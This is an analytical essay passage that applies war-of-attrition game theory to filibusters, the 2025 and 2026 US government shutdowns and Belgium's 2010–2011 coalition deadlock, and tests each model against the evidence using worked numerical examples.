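An ordinary duration model puts all contests in one group and assumes that any of them could end by concession at any time. A change in how many sides are strong would therefore appear in its estimates as a change in how fast sides concede. Suppose that in the 100-day game with stakes of 2, a new rule lowers each side's chance of being strong from 65% to 50%. The share of contests that last until the end falls from 42% to 25%, and the day by which weak sides have left moves from day 58 to day 75.

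Up to day 58, the concession rate is the same under both rules. After the change, weak sides bluff for longer, and the average rate over all days fought rises because fewer contests are between two strong sides. A model with a single constant rate, estimated by dividing the number of concessions by the total number of days fought, would give 0.98% a day before the change and 1.41% after it. This would wrongly suggest that sides now give in 44% faster.

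### Doubts about the evidence

Dion and colleagues argue that this kind of mixture is a sign that filibusters convey information, and that they still do. In their book *Filibuster*, Gregory Wawro and Eric Schickler disagree about modern filibusters. They argue that when senators had to hold the floor, a long fight showed how much they cared about an issue, because those who cared little would not have bothered. Now a senator only has to object, which reveals very little. Wawro also told a Senate committee that filibusters were rare between 1917 and 1975, whereas nearly every contested bill now faces the threat of one.

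A study of how long filibusters lasted can't settle this disagreement, because it leaves out the bills that the majority never brought up because of silent obstruction. When a weak majority knows that the minority is strong, no public contest takes place, so the case never enters the data.

No one has directly observed how strong each side is, either. Boehmke and colleagues infer that both sides were strong when a contest was long, so its length can't also be independent evidence that strong sides fight longer. A better test would measure each side's strength beforehand, using, for instance, polls of its voters on the bill and the number of other bills waiting for floor time.

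The Senate's timetable could also produce this pattern of durations. Suppose some filibustered bills have enough votes for cloture and others do not. Filibusters of the first group would end after a few days, once senators had filed the petition, waited for the vote and used up the debate allowed afterwards. Filibusters of the second group would continue until the majority ran out of time. Here too, some filibusters end within a limited period and others don't, but there is no bluffing, and the outcome depends on a vote count that party leaders may have known from the start. Fong calculates that the full procedure can take up to 11 days of session under today's rules, so an estimated t* of about that length would be weak evidence of bluffing.

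The assumption that the prize shrinks during the session is also weak. A majority that wins early has more time left for other bills, but a law stays in force after the Congress that passed it has ended. The Civil Rights Act would have been worth almost as much to its supporters on the last day of the session as on the first. If the prize hardly shrinks, the game predicts a nearly constant concession rate, rather than a rising one, until the weak sides have dropped out. Boehmke and colleagues built the rising rate into their method, so their estimates are not evidence for it.

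Senators may also filibuster without expecting the other side to give in. In a model by Gibbs (2024), obstruction shows a party's own voters which issues the party puts first, and it works as a signal because it is burdensome. That would explain why some sides are strong. But the signal is then meant mainly for voters, and the opposing party may learn nothing new from a long filibuster.

### Deadlock when nobody is waiting

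The main rival explanation comes from the political scientist Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) and does not rely on private information or losses from delay. Krehbiel argued that a bill passes only if it attracts the pivotal voters, the legislators whose consent is needed to reach the required majorities. In the Senate, as Feinleib summarises it, both the median senator and the senator who supplies the 60th vote must prefer the bill to the status quo.

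Fong's account of another model, by Krehbiel and Krehbiel, includes an example that divides the senators into four groups by the hourly minimum wage they want.

| Group | Senators | Preferred minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme liberals | 40 | $15 |
| Moderate liberals | 15 | $11 |
| Moderate conservatives | 15 | $10 |
| Extreme conservatives | 30 | $0 |

Suppose the wage is already $10.50. The 55 liberals want to raise it and the 45 conservatives want to lower it, but neither side has 60 votes. The same is true of any wage from $10 to $11. Political scientists call this range the gridlock interval, because no proposal to change a policy inside it can pass. If the wage were below $10, 70 senators would vote for some increase, and if it were above $11, 60 would vote for some cut. With simple majority rule, the 55 liberals could raise any wage below $11, and the interval would shrink to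 just $11.

A presidential veto can widen the interval, because Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override one, or 67 senators if all vote. If the president also wanted $15 and vetoed any cut when the wage was already lower, the 60 senators who wanted to reduce a wage of $12 could not do so. The gridlock interval would then run from $10 to $15.

No side has to give anything up for the wage to stay at $10.50. The deadlock can last for decades even if the groups know one another's preferences perfectly. It ends when an election replaces some senators or when circumstances move the status quo out of the interval. If prices rose by a little more than 5%, for example, a wage of $10.50 would buy less than $10 does now, and 70 senators would support an increase. A researcher could predict this from votes and price data without knowing how long the parties were willing to fight.

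The 60-vote requirement needs explaining, however, because 51 senators can set it aside by establishing a new precedent. Democrats did this for most nominations in 2013, and Republicans did it for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. Krehbiel and Krehbiel argue that moderates in the majority keep the filibuster to restrain their own leader, who controls which proposals reach the floor. Suppose the minimum wage is $7.25 and the leader is an extreme liberal. Without the filibuster, the leader would propose $12, which would pass with 55 votes because moderate liberals prefer it to $7.25. With the filibuster, the leader also needs moderate conservatives, who will accept at most $11. Moderate liberals prefer $11 to $12, so they have a reason to keep the rule.

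### Which bills fit which explanation

The talking filibusters of the past are the best candidates for a war of attrition, since continuing was a burden on both sides. In 1917, opponents of arming American merchant ships had to hold the floor only until the session ended, and they did. Southern Democrats used filibusters to kill nine of the twelve civil rights bills that the Senate considered between 1901 and 1956. In 1957 they let a bill pass after Lyndon Johnson, the majority leader, threatened to introduce cloture by simple majority. They conceded because they might have lost the filibuster altogether, which was a much larger loss than another week of speeches.

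Even the longest filibuster only partly fits the war of attrition model. The filibuster against the 1964 Civil Rights Act ended when 71 senators voted for cloture, four more than the two-thirds majority required. The bill's supporters won by finding enough votes, as pivotal politics would require, rather than by exhausting its opponents. The delay may have helped by giving supporters time to negotiate, and the disruption may have made undecided senators more eager to settle, but in neither case did one side give up.

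The 2026 dispute over the SAVE America Act, a voting bill requiring proof of citizenship, is a clearer case. The House passed the bill by 218 to 213 in February. Some Republican senators wanted to make the Democrats hold the floor until they tired and let the bill pass by simple majority. The majority leader, John Thune, ruled this out on 26 February, according to JURIST's *Senate bill requiring proof of citizenship stalls after procedural negotiations fail* (2026). He later told Fox News, in *SAVE America Act debate expected to plow through weekend*, that "nobody really knows how this ends". In the game's terms, this looks like a weak majority declining to fight a minority it believed was strong.

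Later votes suggest a simpler reason, which is that the bill may have lacked a majority. In March, a related amendment received 53 votes for cloture, seven short of the number needed (Senate Press Gallery, 2026). In June, an attempt to attach the bill to a budget package failed by 48 votes to 50, with four Republicans voting against it (Democracy Docket, *Senate rejects yet another GOP push to revive SAVE America Act*, 2026). If the bill itself had no more support than the June attempt, it would have failed even if Republicans had worn out every Democrat.

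Republicans had a brief contest of endurance among themselves in August. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Senators head for the exits without meeting Trump's demands for voting bill* (2026) reported that a group led by Mike Lee refused to adjourn for the summer without passing the bill. After a nearly 20-hour session, the group settled for a plan to try again in September, using a budget bill. Lee acknowledged that they did not have the means to pass it.

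Many other bills fail for reasons unrelated to the filibuster. Fong writes that Curry and Lee's *One Obstacle among Many* shows that disagreements between the chambers, conflicts with the president and splits within the majority party would stop many of them even under simple majority rule.

Some bills with enough votes to pass still fail because the Senate is short of time. A few senators can't block a bill that has 60 supporters, but they can force the Senate to spend as many as 11 days on it. Fong and Krehbiel study how a minority uses such delay. Fong illustrates their model with a proposed reform that would lower the number of votes needed for cloture in steps to 51. A minority of 49 could then delay each bill by up to 23 days but could no longer block it.

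Suppose the majority has 46 days left and four bills, A, B, C and D, worth 10, 7, 4 and 4 to it. The minority would lose 13, 9, 3 and 4 if they passed. If the minority delays every bill as long as it can, the majority has time only for A and B, and the minority loses 22. The minority can do better by offering to let C and D through in 11 days each. The majority then passes A, C and D in 45 days, gaining 18 instead of 17, and the minority loses only 20. Bill B has majority support but fails because the two sides bargained over scarce time, without either having to outlast the other.

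Pivotal politics or a shortage of time explains most blocked bills in today's Senate better than a war of attrition does, because opponents can hold out with little effort and the majority rarely forces a prolonged debate. Researchers will be able to check this in the next Congress. Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?*, reports that Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027 and disagree about whether to change the rule. If they keep it, pivotal politics predicts that a bill supported by all 56 will pass only if at least four Republicans also support it. In a war of attrition, Republicans would instead let a bill through after weeks of exhausting debate, although neither the bill nor any senator's position on it had changed.

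## The US federal shutdown of 2025

The US government shut down on 1 October 2025 because Congress had passed neither a budget for the new fiscal year nor a stopgap bill to extend the old one. Agencies sent about 900,000 employees home without pay and kept many others working unpaid. Late on 12 November, President Trump signed a bill reopening the government. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *What You Need for the End of the Fiscal Year* (2025) puts the shutdown's length at 43 days, the usual figure. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025) counts 42 because it leaves out the day of the signing.

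The 2025 shutdown looked much like a war of attrition. Just before it began, Semafor's *Both parties prepare for a long US shutdown* (2025) reported that each party planned to wait until the other gave in.

### Demands, votes and pressure

Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, but under the Senate's 60-vote rule they needed Democratic support. They wanted to continue existing spending until 21 November without other changes. Democrats wanted to extend the enhanced subsidies for health insurance bought under the Affordable Care Act, which were about to expire. Fortune (2025) reported that without them, premiums in that market would more than double on average. The Congressional Budget Office put the price of a permanent extension at $383 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democratic senators stand by vote to end shutdown* (2025). John Thune, the Senate majority leader,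 refused to negotiate until the government reopened.

The House passed the Republican bill by 217 votes to 212 on 19 September. In the Senate it failed twice on passage before the shutdown and then in 12 procedural votes between 1 October and 4 November. Between 49 and 55 senators voted in favour in each of these 12, according to the official record (GovInfo, 2025), and absences explain most of the variation. The table lists the main new pressures, each with the Senate vote that followed. The date of the first missed paycheck comes from the bank UBS.

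| Date | New pressure | Next Senate vote on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | Funding lapses | 55–45 on 1 October |
| 24 October | Most federal employees miss a paycheck for the first time | 54–45 on 28 October |
| 1 November | Food aid for more than 41 million people does not go out on time; insurance enrolment opens at higher prices | 54–44 on 4 November |
| 7 November | Airlines start cancelling flights under a federal order | 60–40 on 9 November |

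The votes alone gave no sign that the shutdown was about to end. Maynard Smith predicted the same pattern in animal displays, where the eventual loser should show no weakening until it quits.

Eight members of the Democratic caucus supplied the votes on 9 November. Catherine Cortez Masto, John Fetterman and Angus King had been voting to reopen the government since 1 October. The other five, Dick Durbin, Maggie Hassan, Tim Kaine, Jacky Rosen and Jeanne Shaheen, switched to join them.

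The outcome was close to a full concession by Democrats, who did not get the subsidies. OPB's *The longest government shutdown in US history comes to a close* (2025) reported that Thune promised only a Senate vote on them in December. Congress then let them expire. The bill reversed about 4,000 layoffs, guaranteed back pay and funded food aid until the following September. But the administration had ordered those layoffs during the shutdown, and a 2019 law already required back pay, although an administration memo disputed this. Much of what Democrats won therefore undid harm from the shutdown. Their clearest new gain was a ban on further mass layoffs until 30 January.

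### What the game predicted

The stake was large and members of Congress were still paid, so the model predicted a long contest. But the shutdown's length is weak evidence for the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Past Government Shutdowns* lists earlier long shutdowns of 21, 16 and 34 full days. If such shutdowns ended at a constant rate with the same average, about 24 days, one in six would last at least 42.

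The timing of the concession is more informative. When waiting suddenly becomes more harmful, concessions should become more frequent, and the Democrats conceded 16 days after the first missed paycheck, eight days after the disruption to food aid and two days after the first flight cuts. In mid-October, by contrast, the administration had found other money to pay the troops, and OPB's *With some shutdown pain points delayed for now* (2025) reported on 17 October that talks were going nowhere.

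Party leaders behaved as if they understood this. Senators proposed separate bills to fund food aid or pay air traffic controllers, but Republican leaders and the White House dismissed them. According to E&E News' *4 dynamics shaping the shutdown talks*, they did so partly because such bills would relieve the pressure to end the whole shutdown. Lassen had made the same argument during an earlier federal shutdown, when Republicans were trying to fund popular programmes separately.

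The game did much worse at predicting who would give in. When each side knows only its own losses from delay and the sides otherwise look alike, the side losing more should concede first. In early November, that side seemed to be the Republicans. On 4 November they lost the elections for governor in Virginia and New Jersey, and the next day Trump called the shutdown "a big factor, negative for the Republicans", according to Michigan Public's *Trump says election puts shutdown pressure on Republicans* (2025). But the law firm Steptoe (2025) had written on 31 October that recent polls showed Republicans gaining ground, particularly among independents.

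Even well-informed observers disagreed about whether the November elections would help end the shutdown. Thune said on 3 November that the end of the elections would help reopen the government, according to WMAL (2025). Three days later, Bloomberg Government's *Democrats Emboldened by Election Victories* (2025) reported that the results had made Democrats less flexible, and the Associated Press (2025) reported fresh doubts about a deal. The Democrats conceded that weekend.

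The shutdown may have hurt Democrats more because they care more about federal workers and people who need food aid. The senators' own explanations offer some support for this. *8 Democrats voted with Republicans on a shutdown deal* (Groves, 2025) reports that Hassan spoke of families struggling to buy groceries, and Cortez Masto of the longest food bank lines since the pandemic. They may well have been sincere, but they were defending an unpopular vote after casting it.

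If Thune had agreed to extend the subsidies on 9 November instead, commentators would have said that the election defeats had made the shutdown too painful for Republicans, and they could have quoted Trump as evidence. A war-of-attrition model can fit either outcome if the side that concedes is always assumed to have had the higher cost, so it predicts nothing. To avoid this, a researcher would have to choose a measure of cost in September, before the shutdown began, such as the share of voters blaming each party, and keep to it whatever happened.

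### Costs that change in public view

The basic game fixes each side's waiting cost at the start, but much of the cost of this shutdown depended on events nobody could foresee. *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023) studies a contest in which conditions change at random and both sides can see them. In this model, a change that makes fighting more painful for one side makes it less painful for the other.

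Let x be the percentage of voters who blame Side 1 minus the percentage who blame Side 2. Each side follows a fixed rule, without randomizing. Side 1 gives in if x rises to an upper threshold, b, and Side 2 gives in if x falls to a lower threshold, a. Between the thresholds, both sides prefer to fight because each hopes that opinion will move its way.

There is only one equilibrium, because at extreme values of x the favoured side gains from the fight itself and would never quit. Its opponent must then give in. Each side can work back from these extremes to less lopsided conditions, and the reasoning leads to a single pair of thresholds. If opinion has no tendency to move in either direction and the sides do not discount the future, the thresholds satisfy

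(2/σ²) ∫ₐᵇ (x − a) c₁(x) dx = v and (2/σ²) ∫ₐᵇ (b − x) c₂(x) dx = v,

where σ measures how much opinion typically moves in a day, c₁ and c₂ are the daily waiting costs, and v is the stake. Side 1's chance of winning is (b − x)/(b − a).

For example, suppose the stake is 100 and σ is one point. Each side loses 0.8 a day when voters blame both equally, and each extra point of blame on one side raises its daily cost by 0.12 and lowers the other's by 0.12. The thresholds are then five points in either direction. Starting from equal blame, the contest lasts 25 days on average, and each side expects to gain 30. In the basic game with a fixed cost of 0.8, it would last 62.5 days on average, and neither side would expect to gain anything. If Side 1 starts two points behind, it wins 30% of the time. This removes the odd result that the side hurt more by waiting is more likely to win.

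The model also predicts few very short contests, because opinion takes time to reach a threshold. In the example, fewer than 1% of contests end within three days, whereas 11% would if they ended at a constant rate and had the same average length.

The November elections were the most visible shift in opinion during the shutdown, and they favoured the Democrats. In Gieczewski's model this should have brought a Republican surrender closer, but the Democrats gave in, which counts against the model if x measures electoral blame. In an extended version, conditions can also worsen for both sides at once, as they did with the flight cuts, and this can end a contest without any change in blame. If the shared part of the daily cost in the example doubled from 0.8 to 1.6, the thresholds would move in from five points to about 3.8, and a side four points behind would give in at once. But the side that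 gives in should still be the one that is behind, and the evidence does not show that the Democrats were. The model also assumes that opinion does not tend to drift back towards the middle, which may not be true of blame for a shutdown.

A side in this model can also give up part of the prize and keep fighting for the rest. This helps only if it weakens the opponent's will to fight more than its own, so it never works when both sides value every part of the prize equally, as with a sum of money. The ban on layoffs was different, because Republicans probably valued the power to dismiss federal employees for the next 80 days less than Kaine valued protecting them. Kaine, who put the number of federal employees in Virginia at 320,000, told MSNBC that the protections for them persuaded him to vote yes. However, Republicans gave up this power in exchange for votes, whereas Gieczewski considers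 concessions made without any promise in return.

### Waiting for an election

Kaine also said he had voted with the Democrats for about 40 days while campaigning in Virginia, and reconsidered when he returned to Washington after the election. Ortner (2017), in *A theory of political gridlock*, explains why an election might delay a deal in this way. In the model, two parties bargain over a policy while their popularity rises and falls, and an agreement can change their popularity. Whichever party is more popular on election day wins an office whose benefits it cannot share with the loser.

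Suppose the policy is worth at most 1 to each party and winning the election is worth 20. If the minority party makes a deal just before the vote, its disappointed supporters stay home and its chance of winning falls from 50% to 40%. This is an expected loss of 2, more than the party could gain from even a deal entirely on its own terms, so it refuses every offer. The majority would gain 2 from the deal, but it cannot transfer any of the benefits of office to the minority. After the election, a deal can no longer affect the result, so the parties can agree.

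Deadlock is therefore most likely when the election is near and the parties are about equally popular. If one party is far ahead, the deal will not change who wins, and if the election is far off, later events will probably matter more. Ortner also shows that elections cause deadlock only when the policies a party wants would lose it votes. If those policies would make the party more popular, the two sides can always agree.

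Kaine's account fits this theory well, but the elections of 2025 do so less. They did not decide who controlled Congress or the presidency, and the Democrats won sweeping victories. If the parties expected such victories, a deal in October would hardly have changed the results.

Simsek and Yildiz (2016), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, offer an explanation based on optimism instead of votes. Suppose two people are dividing a dollar, and an event such as an election will soon settle their relative bargaining strength for a long time. Each expects to be the stronger one and to get 75 cents. If a dollar after the event is worth 80 cents today, waiting is worth 60 cents to each. Satisfying both today would take $1.20, so they wait. With these expectations, they wait whenever a dollar after the event is worth more than two thirds of a dollar today. After the event,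 they can no longer disagree about its result, and they settle on terms that favour the winner.

During the shutdown, Democrats hoped that the opening of insurance enrolment on 1 November would put pressure on Republicans. Senator Peter Welch said some families in Vermont already faced insurance increases of $25,000. Some Republicans hoped that Democrats would become more flexible after 4 November. By 9 November both dates had passed, and neither party had an obvious reason to expect better terms the following week.

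The terms of the settlement are harder to explain. Simsek and Yildiz predict that a settlement after an election will favour the winner, but the Democrats won the elections and then gave up their main demand. The elections also left every seat in Congress unchanged, so they did not resolve the parties' bargaining strength as the model requires.

The timing also does not show that the elections ended the shutdown. Senators below the leadership were already shifting by 29 October, according to more than a dozen sources cited in Everett (2025), *Thaw in shutdown talks raises senators’ hopes for a deal next week*. The elections, the disruption to food aid and the flight cuts then all came within a week of one another, so their effects cannot be separated using the date of the deal.

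### Five senators, not a party

All these models treat each party as a single player, but the Democrats split over the deal. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, and most of the caucus voted against it. The shutdown ended because five senators changed their votes. OPB (2025) noted that Republicans needed exactly five.

A party's average waiting cost is therefore a poor predictor of when it will concede. Suppose the daily costs of the 44 Democratic holdouts were spread evenly between 1 and 4. The median cost would be 2.5, but the fifth highest would be about 3.7, and the party could hold out only as long as the senator with that cost did.

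A Republican concession required the agreement of many more people than a Democratic one. Even with all 47 members of the Democratic caucus in favour, a bill extending the subsidies needed 13 Republican senators, a vote in a House whose Republican leaders controlled the agenda, and the president's signature. Even if both parties had suffered equally, the Democrats would therefore have been more likely to give in first. The vote counts were available on 1 October, so this prediction does not depend on judging afterwards who suffered more. They were also a better predictor of who would lose than any measure of blame.

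In terms of pivotal politics, the status quo grew worse every day until the 60th senator preferred the Republican bill. That does not explain why five senators who could foresee the damage waited 40 days. Shaheen, quoted in Axios' *Which Senate Democrats voted to end the shutdown?* (2025), said weeks of talks had made it clear that Republicans would not address health care during the shutdown. King said that the strategy had been to bring Republicans to the table and that this "wasn't going to happen". Both explanations match the private-information version of the game, in which a weak side concedes once it decides that its rival is not bluffing.

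Axios also noted that none of the eight would face voters in 2026, since six were not up for election and two were retiring. This is less striking given that only about a third of Senate seats come up at each election. Virginia's two senators make a better comparison, because both are Democrats and represent the same federal workers. Kaine was one of the eight, but Mark Warner, who was up for re-election in 2026, voted no.

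A second contest may have taken place within the Democratic Party. Between 10 and 12 Democratic senators had joined the negotiations, and the moderates expected more of them to vote yes than did. Some of those who voted no may have wanted the government to reopen but preferred to let a colleague take the blame for the deal, which prominent Democrats called a "betrayal" within hours.

### The lapses of 2026

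Funding lapsed twice more in early 2026, and Democrats held out for longer, which suggests that their earlier concession had not shown them to be weak. After federal border agents killed Alex Pretti on 24 January, Democrats demanded new limits on immigration officers, such as requiring judicial warrants. Every Democratic senator voted against the funding package on 29 January. A four-day partial shutdown followed, and then a 76-day shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security alone, from 14 February to 30 April.

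The game can explain the greater length of this shutdown without reference to reputation. Only one department was closed, so waiting did less harm, and a 2025 law separately funded the immigration agencies that Democrats wanted to restrain. The harm grew in March, when airport screeners missed their first full paycheck and some passengers waited nearly four hours. Trump then ordered the department to pay the screeners from other funds, and the shutdown lasted another month.

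On 27 March the Senate agreed to fund the department except for two immigration agencies, but the Republican leaders of the House refused to hold a vote on the bill until 30 April. During that month, the dispute was between the Senate and those leaders rather than between the parties. The bill did not include the limits that Democrats wanted, but it also withheld annual funding for the two agencies. Republicans planned to provide that funding later through a budget bill that needed no Democratic votes, so it is hard to say which party conceded.

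In May 2026 the Senate voted unanimously to withhold senators' pay during shutdowns. By July, according to Axios' *Senate feeling good about avoiding pre-election shutdown* (2026), neither party wanted a funding lapse during the midterm campaign. Senator Shaheen favoured a stopgap lasting beyond the election so that funding would not get "all bound up in partisan discussions". On 1 September the House voted 370 to 48 for a stopgap to extend funding to 11 December.

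The stopgap seems to contradict the theories that predict deadlock before an election, but it settled none of the disputes over spending. It postponed them until the parties knew who had won, as Ortner, and Simsek and Yildiz, would expect. The deadlock continued, but it was no longer a war of attrition because the government was open.

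## Forming a government when more than two parties must agree

In most parliamentary democracies no party wins a majority of seats, so several parties must agree before a new government can take office. Until they do, the outgoing ministers usually stay on as caretakers. Belgium had a caretaker government for 541 days in 2010 and 2011, and journalists and economists have treated it as the standard example of political deadlock.

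### Belgium's 541 days

Belgium's government formation is usually counted from the election of 13 June 2010 to 6 December 2011, when the new government took office. It matched the previous world record, Cambodia's 353 days, on 1 June 2011.

Belgian parties compete almost entirely for voters who speak their own language. Twelve of them won seats in the 150-member Chamber of Representatives. The Flemish nationalist N-VA had 27 and the French-speaking Socialist Party (PS) had 26. Dutch-speaking parties wanted to move powers from the federal state to the regions, and French-speaking parties mostly preferred the status quo. Dutch speakers also wanted to split Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde, an electoral district that let French speakers in the Flemish suburbs vote for candidates in Brussels. This dispute had brought down Yves Leterme's government in April 2010, after five months. Most Flemish parties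 wanted to close the deficit by cutting spending, while most French-speaking ones also wanted to raise taxes.

The reform of the state needed two thirds of the Chamber, or 100 seats, and a majority in each language group. The seven parties that negotiated in 2010 held 105 seats, so six of the seven could each have blocked a reform by walking out. In July 2011 the N-VA, the largest party, rejected a compromise drafted by Elio Di Rupo, the leader of the PS. The Flemish Christian Democrats (CD&V) had refused to negotiate without the N-VA, but now they agreed to do so, and eight other parties resumed talks. They settled the electoral district in September and the rest of the reform by 11 October. Six of them agreed on a budget in late November and then formed the government.

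Leterme's ministers ran the country throughout. A caretaker cabinet is supposed to handle only routine business, but this one prepared the 2011 budget, sent aircraft to the war in Libya and took over the Belgian arm of Dexia, a failing bank. The regions and language communities, which run the schools and many other services, had their own governments.

### Collecting votes for an unpopular bill

With more than two players, one concession may not be enough to end the contest. In *The Generalized War of Attrition* (1999), the economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer model N + K contestants competing for N prizes, so K of them must give in. They use the model to explain how long it takes to assemble a majority for a bill. In *Why Every Economist Should Learn Some Auction Theory*, Klemperer (2000) describes each politician as hoping to avoid publicly supporting a necessary but unpopular policy,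 so the prize is not having to vote for it.

Suppose five legislators are holding out on a tax rise that needs three of their votes, so two can avoid voting for it. All five lose the same amount each week while the bill is stalled. Avoiding a vote for the tax rise is worth between 0 and 12 weeks of that loss to each legislator, with every value equally likely, and only that legislator knows the value.

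If declaring support ends a legislator's own costs, two of the five declare at once. The legislator who minds the vote least is the next to give in, and can avoid declaring only if three others do so first. That cannot happen in the next moment, so waiting only adds to this legislator's costs. The same is true of the next legislator, who still needs two others to declare. This immediately leaves N + 1 legislators, here three, who try to outwait each other because one more declaration will spare the other two. Their contest lasts four weeks on average.

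Klemperer concedes that this cannot literally happen, since the legislators need time to discover which of them minds least. The result describes what happens as the cost that continues after a declaration becomes very small.

If the costs instead continue in full until the bill passes, each legislator picks a date at the start and keeps to it, whatever the others do. In the example, a legislator whose stake is worth v weeks declares after

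T(v) = 24 · [−ln(1 − v/12) − v/12] weeks,

which is about 0.9 weeks for a stake of 3 and 4.6 weeks for a stake of 6. Levin explains why nobody reacts to anyone else. A legislator who is about to declare while several votes are still missing has already lost, and will go on paying either way. All that matters to this legislator is how soon the bill passes. If an early declaration made the others move faster, the legislator would declare early, and if it slowed them down, the legislator would delay. The planned date is the best choice only if it has no effect on theirs.

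The date also does not depend on K. If the group had six members and the bill needed four of their votes, two could still escape and everyone would keep to the same dates.

| Share of the waiting cost that continues after declaring support | Weeks until the first declaration | From first to second | From second to third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6.8 |
| Half | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 5.2 |
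| Almost none | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Coalition talks resemble the first row, because a party that accepts a compromise still can't form a government until the others accept it too. But the Belgian parties did react to one another. CD&V changed its position only after the N-VA had rejected Di Rupo's text.

The five legislators also looked alike at the start, which parties never do. In *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type*, Kambe (2019) found that with more than two players, the set of active players can change during the contest. In *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values*, Li (2026) studies a contest that ends for everyone as soon as one player volunteers to bear the burden. At most one player has any chance of volunteering on the first day, and some of the others have none at first but become active one after another. If the others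 believe that a player is likely to care a lot about the result, they wait longer for that player to volunteer, and the player then does so sooner. CD&V, which had belonged to most Belgian governments since the war, may have been in that position.

### A chair with two possible partners

A party leading coalition talks can sometimes choose between partners. *Multilateral War of Attrition with Majority Rule* (Eraslan, Evdokimov and Niu, 2023, preliminary draft) analyses a chair who must share a sum with one of two rivals. Each of the three demands a fixed share, and the chair's demand is incompatible with either rival's. The rivals can concede only to the chair, while the chair can concede to either of them, and the rival left out gets nothing.

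Suppose the chair and both rivals each demand 75% of the sum being divided, and all three discount the future at 1% a month. With only one rival, each side would concede at a rate of 0.5% a month, and the contest would last 100 months on average. With two, the rivals' combined rate is still 0.5% a month, but the chair must concede at 2.5%. Each rival risks getting nothing if the other settles first, so it will wait only if the chair is much more likely to concede. The average length falls to 33 months, and the share of the sum lost to waiting falls from a half to a quarter.

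The delay disappears if one rival reduces its demand to 74%. If the chair ever conceded, it would choose the rival demanding less, so the one still demanding 75% can't gain by waiting and concedes on the first day. The other rival would then be left out if it waited, so it concedes too. The chair gets its full 75%, and one rival, chosen at random, gets the remaining 25%. Delay is possible only if the rivals' demands are exactly equal and more than twice what the chair would leave them, which here means above 50%.

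In the draft's model, a second rival can also hurt the chair. With one rival, the chair benefits in some equilibria because the rival might give in on the first day. When there are two rivals and both concede gradually, neither gives in on the first day, and the chair expects no more than the 25% it could have had by conceding at once. This result is weaker than the one about unequal demands because it depends on which equilibria are compared.

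For the first year in Belgium, the PS had no such choice, because CD&V would not negotiate without the N-VA. Eraslan and colleagues cite work by Miettinen and Vanberg in which commitments to a demand cause delay when everyone must agree, but not under any majority rule, even if all but one must agree. The Belgian talks moved away from needing everyone's agreement when CD&V became willing to go ahead without the N-VA, and the parties then settled the dispute over the electoral district within two months.

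Contrary to the model's prediction, the N-VA did not rush to lower its demands. Being left out had value for the party, which went into opposition, won 33 seats at the next election and then joined the government.

### One reputation in two disputes

A party may also have to bargain with one partner over regional powers while it bargains with another over taxes. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) extends Abreu and Gul's model of stubborn bargainers to a central player with two opponents who watch each other's disputes. The central player is a strong type either in both disputes or in neither. If it gives in to one opponent, the other learns that it is not strong, and it has to give in to that opponent too.

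Suppose the winner of each dispute gets 60% of its value and the loser gets 40%. Party C's dispute with Party A is worth 3 and its dispute with Party B is worth 1. The chance of being strong is 20% for A, 10% for C and 5% for B. If A and B could not see each other's dispute with C, C would give in to A on the first day half the time, and B would give in to C on the first day half the time. C would expect 1.7 in total and B 0.4.

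When the disputes are public, C also loses its larger dispute with A if it concedes to B. C will risk conceding only if B is giving in much faster, at four times the usual rate in this example. B's reputation therefore grows quickly while it holds out, and B no longer needs to give in on the first day to catch up. C now needs the head start, and it gives in to both opponents on the first day 29% of the time. C's expected payoff falls to 1.6 and B's rises to 0.46. Party A, the strongest, does worse than it would in a separate dispute. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser prove that the central player never gains from the link between the disputes. The link has no effect on payoffs unless one of the opponents is more likely to be strong than anyone else.

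This would give party leaders a good reason to refuse piecemeal deals. The Belgian negotiators made them anyway, settling the electoral district first, then the transfer of powers and finally the budget. The PS compromised on the first two and then argued about the third for six more weeks, although the model predicts that it would surrender immediately. Its earlier compromises were not outright concessions, however, so the other parties may have learned less from them about how far it would go.

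### Waiting for a government that will last

In all these models, everyone would be better off if the eventual agreement came on the first day. In the 1990s, Antonio Merlo and Charles Wilson developed a theory of bargaining in which an immediate agreement need not be better for everyone, because the total to be divided changes over time. Diermeier, Eraslan and Merlo (2001) applied this theory to coalition talks in *A Structural Model of Government Formation*. In their model, the head of state picks a party to lead the talks, that party picks its partners, and all of them must accept the deal. The parties divide the benefit of holding office, which is larger the longer they expect the government to last.

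That expectation changes with political and economic conditions. Let y be how long the government would last if it formed today, and β the value today of receiving 1 after another round of talks. The parties agree as soon as y reaches a threshold, y*, equal to the value of waiting:

y* = β · E[max(y′, y*)],

where y′ is the expected life of a government formed in the next round. Suppose a coalition could expect to last two years in bad conditions and three in good ones, and each is equally likely in any round. If β is 0.9, the threshold is 0.9 × (½ × 3 + ½ × y*), which gives about 2.45 years. The parties turn down a two-year government and wait for good conditions. If β were below 0.8, they would accept either.

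The threshold is the same whichever party makes the offer. The parties may quarrel over ministries, but none can gain by outlasting the others, and the delay is best for the coalition as a whole. It may not be best for the public, which goes without a full government in the meantime.

Waiting can also be useful because it shows who cares most. Kwiek, Marreiros and Vlassopoulos (2019), in *Voting as a War of Attrition*, study committees that must reach a consensus on one of two options. Members who feel strongly hold out longer, so the committee may choose the right option more often than it would by a simple majority vote.

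Diermeier and colleagues estimated their model on 255 governments in nine West European countries between 1947 and 1999. They measured the length of talks by counting attempts to form a government rather than days. The first attempt succeeded in 62% of cases, and 96% of governments needed no more than four attempts. Almost every first attempt succeeded in Germany, Norway and Sweden, whereas the Dutch needed more than two on average and sometimes as many as seven. Majority governments lasted 694 days on average and minority governments 469.

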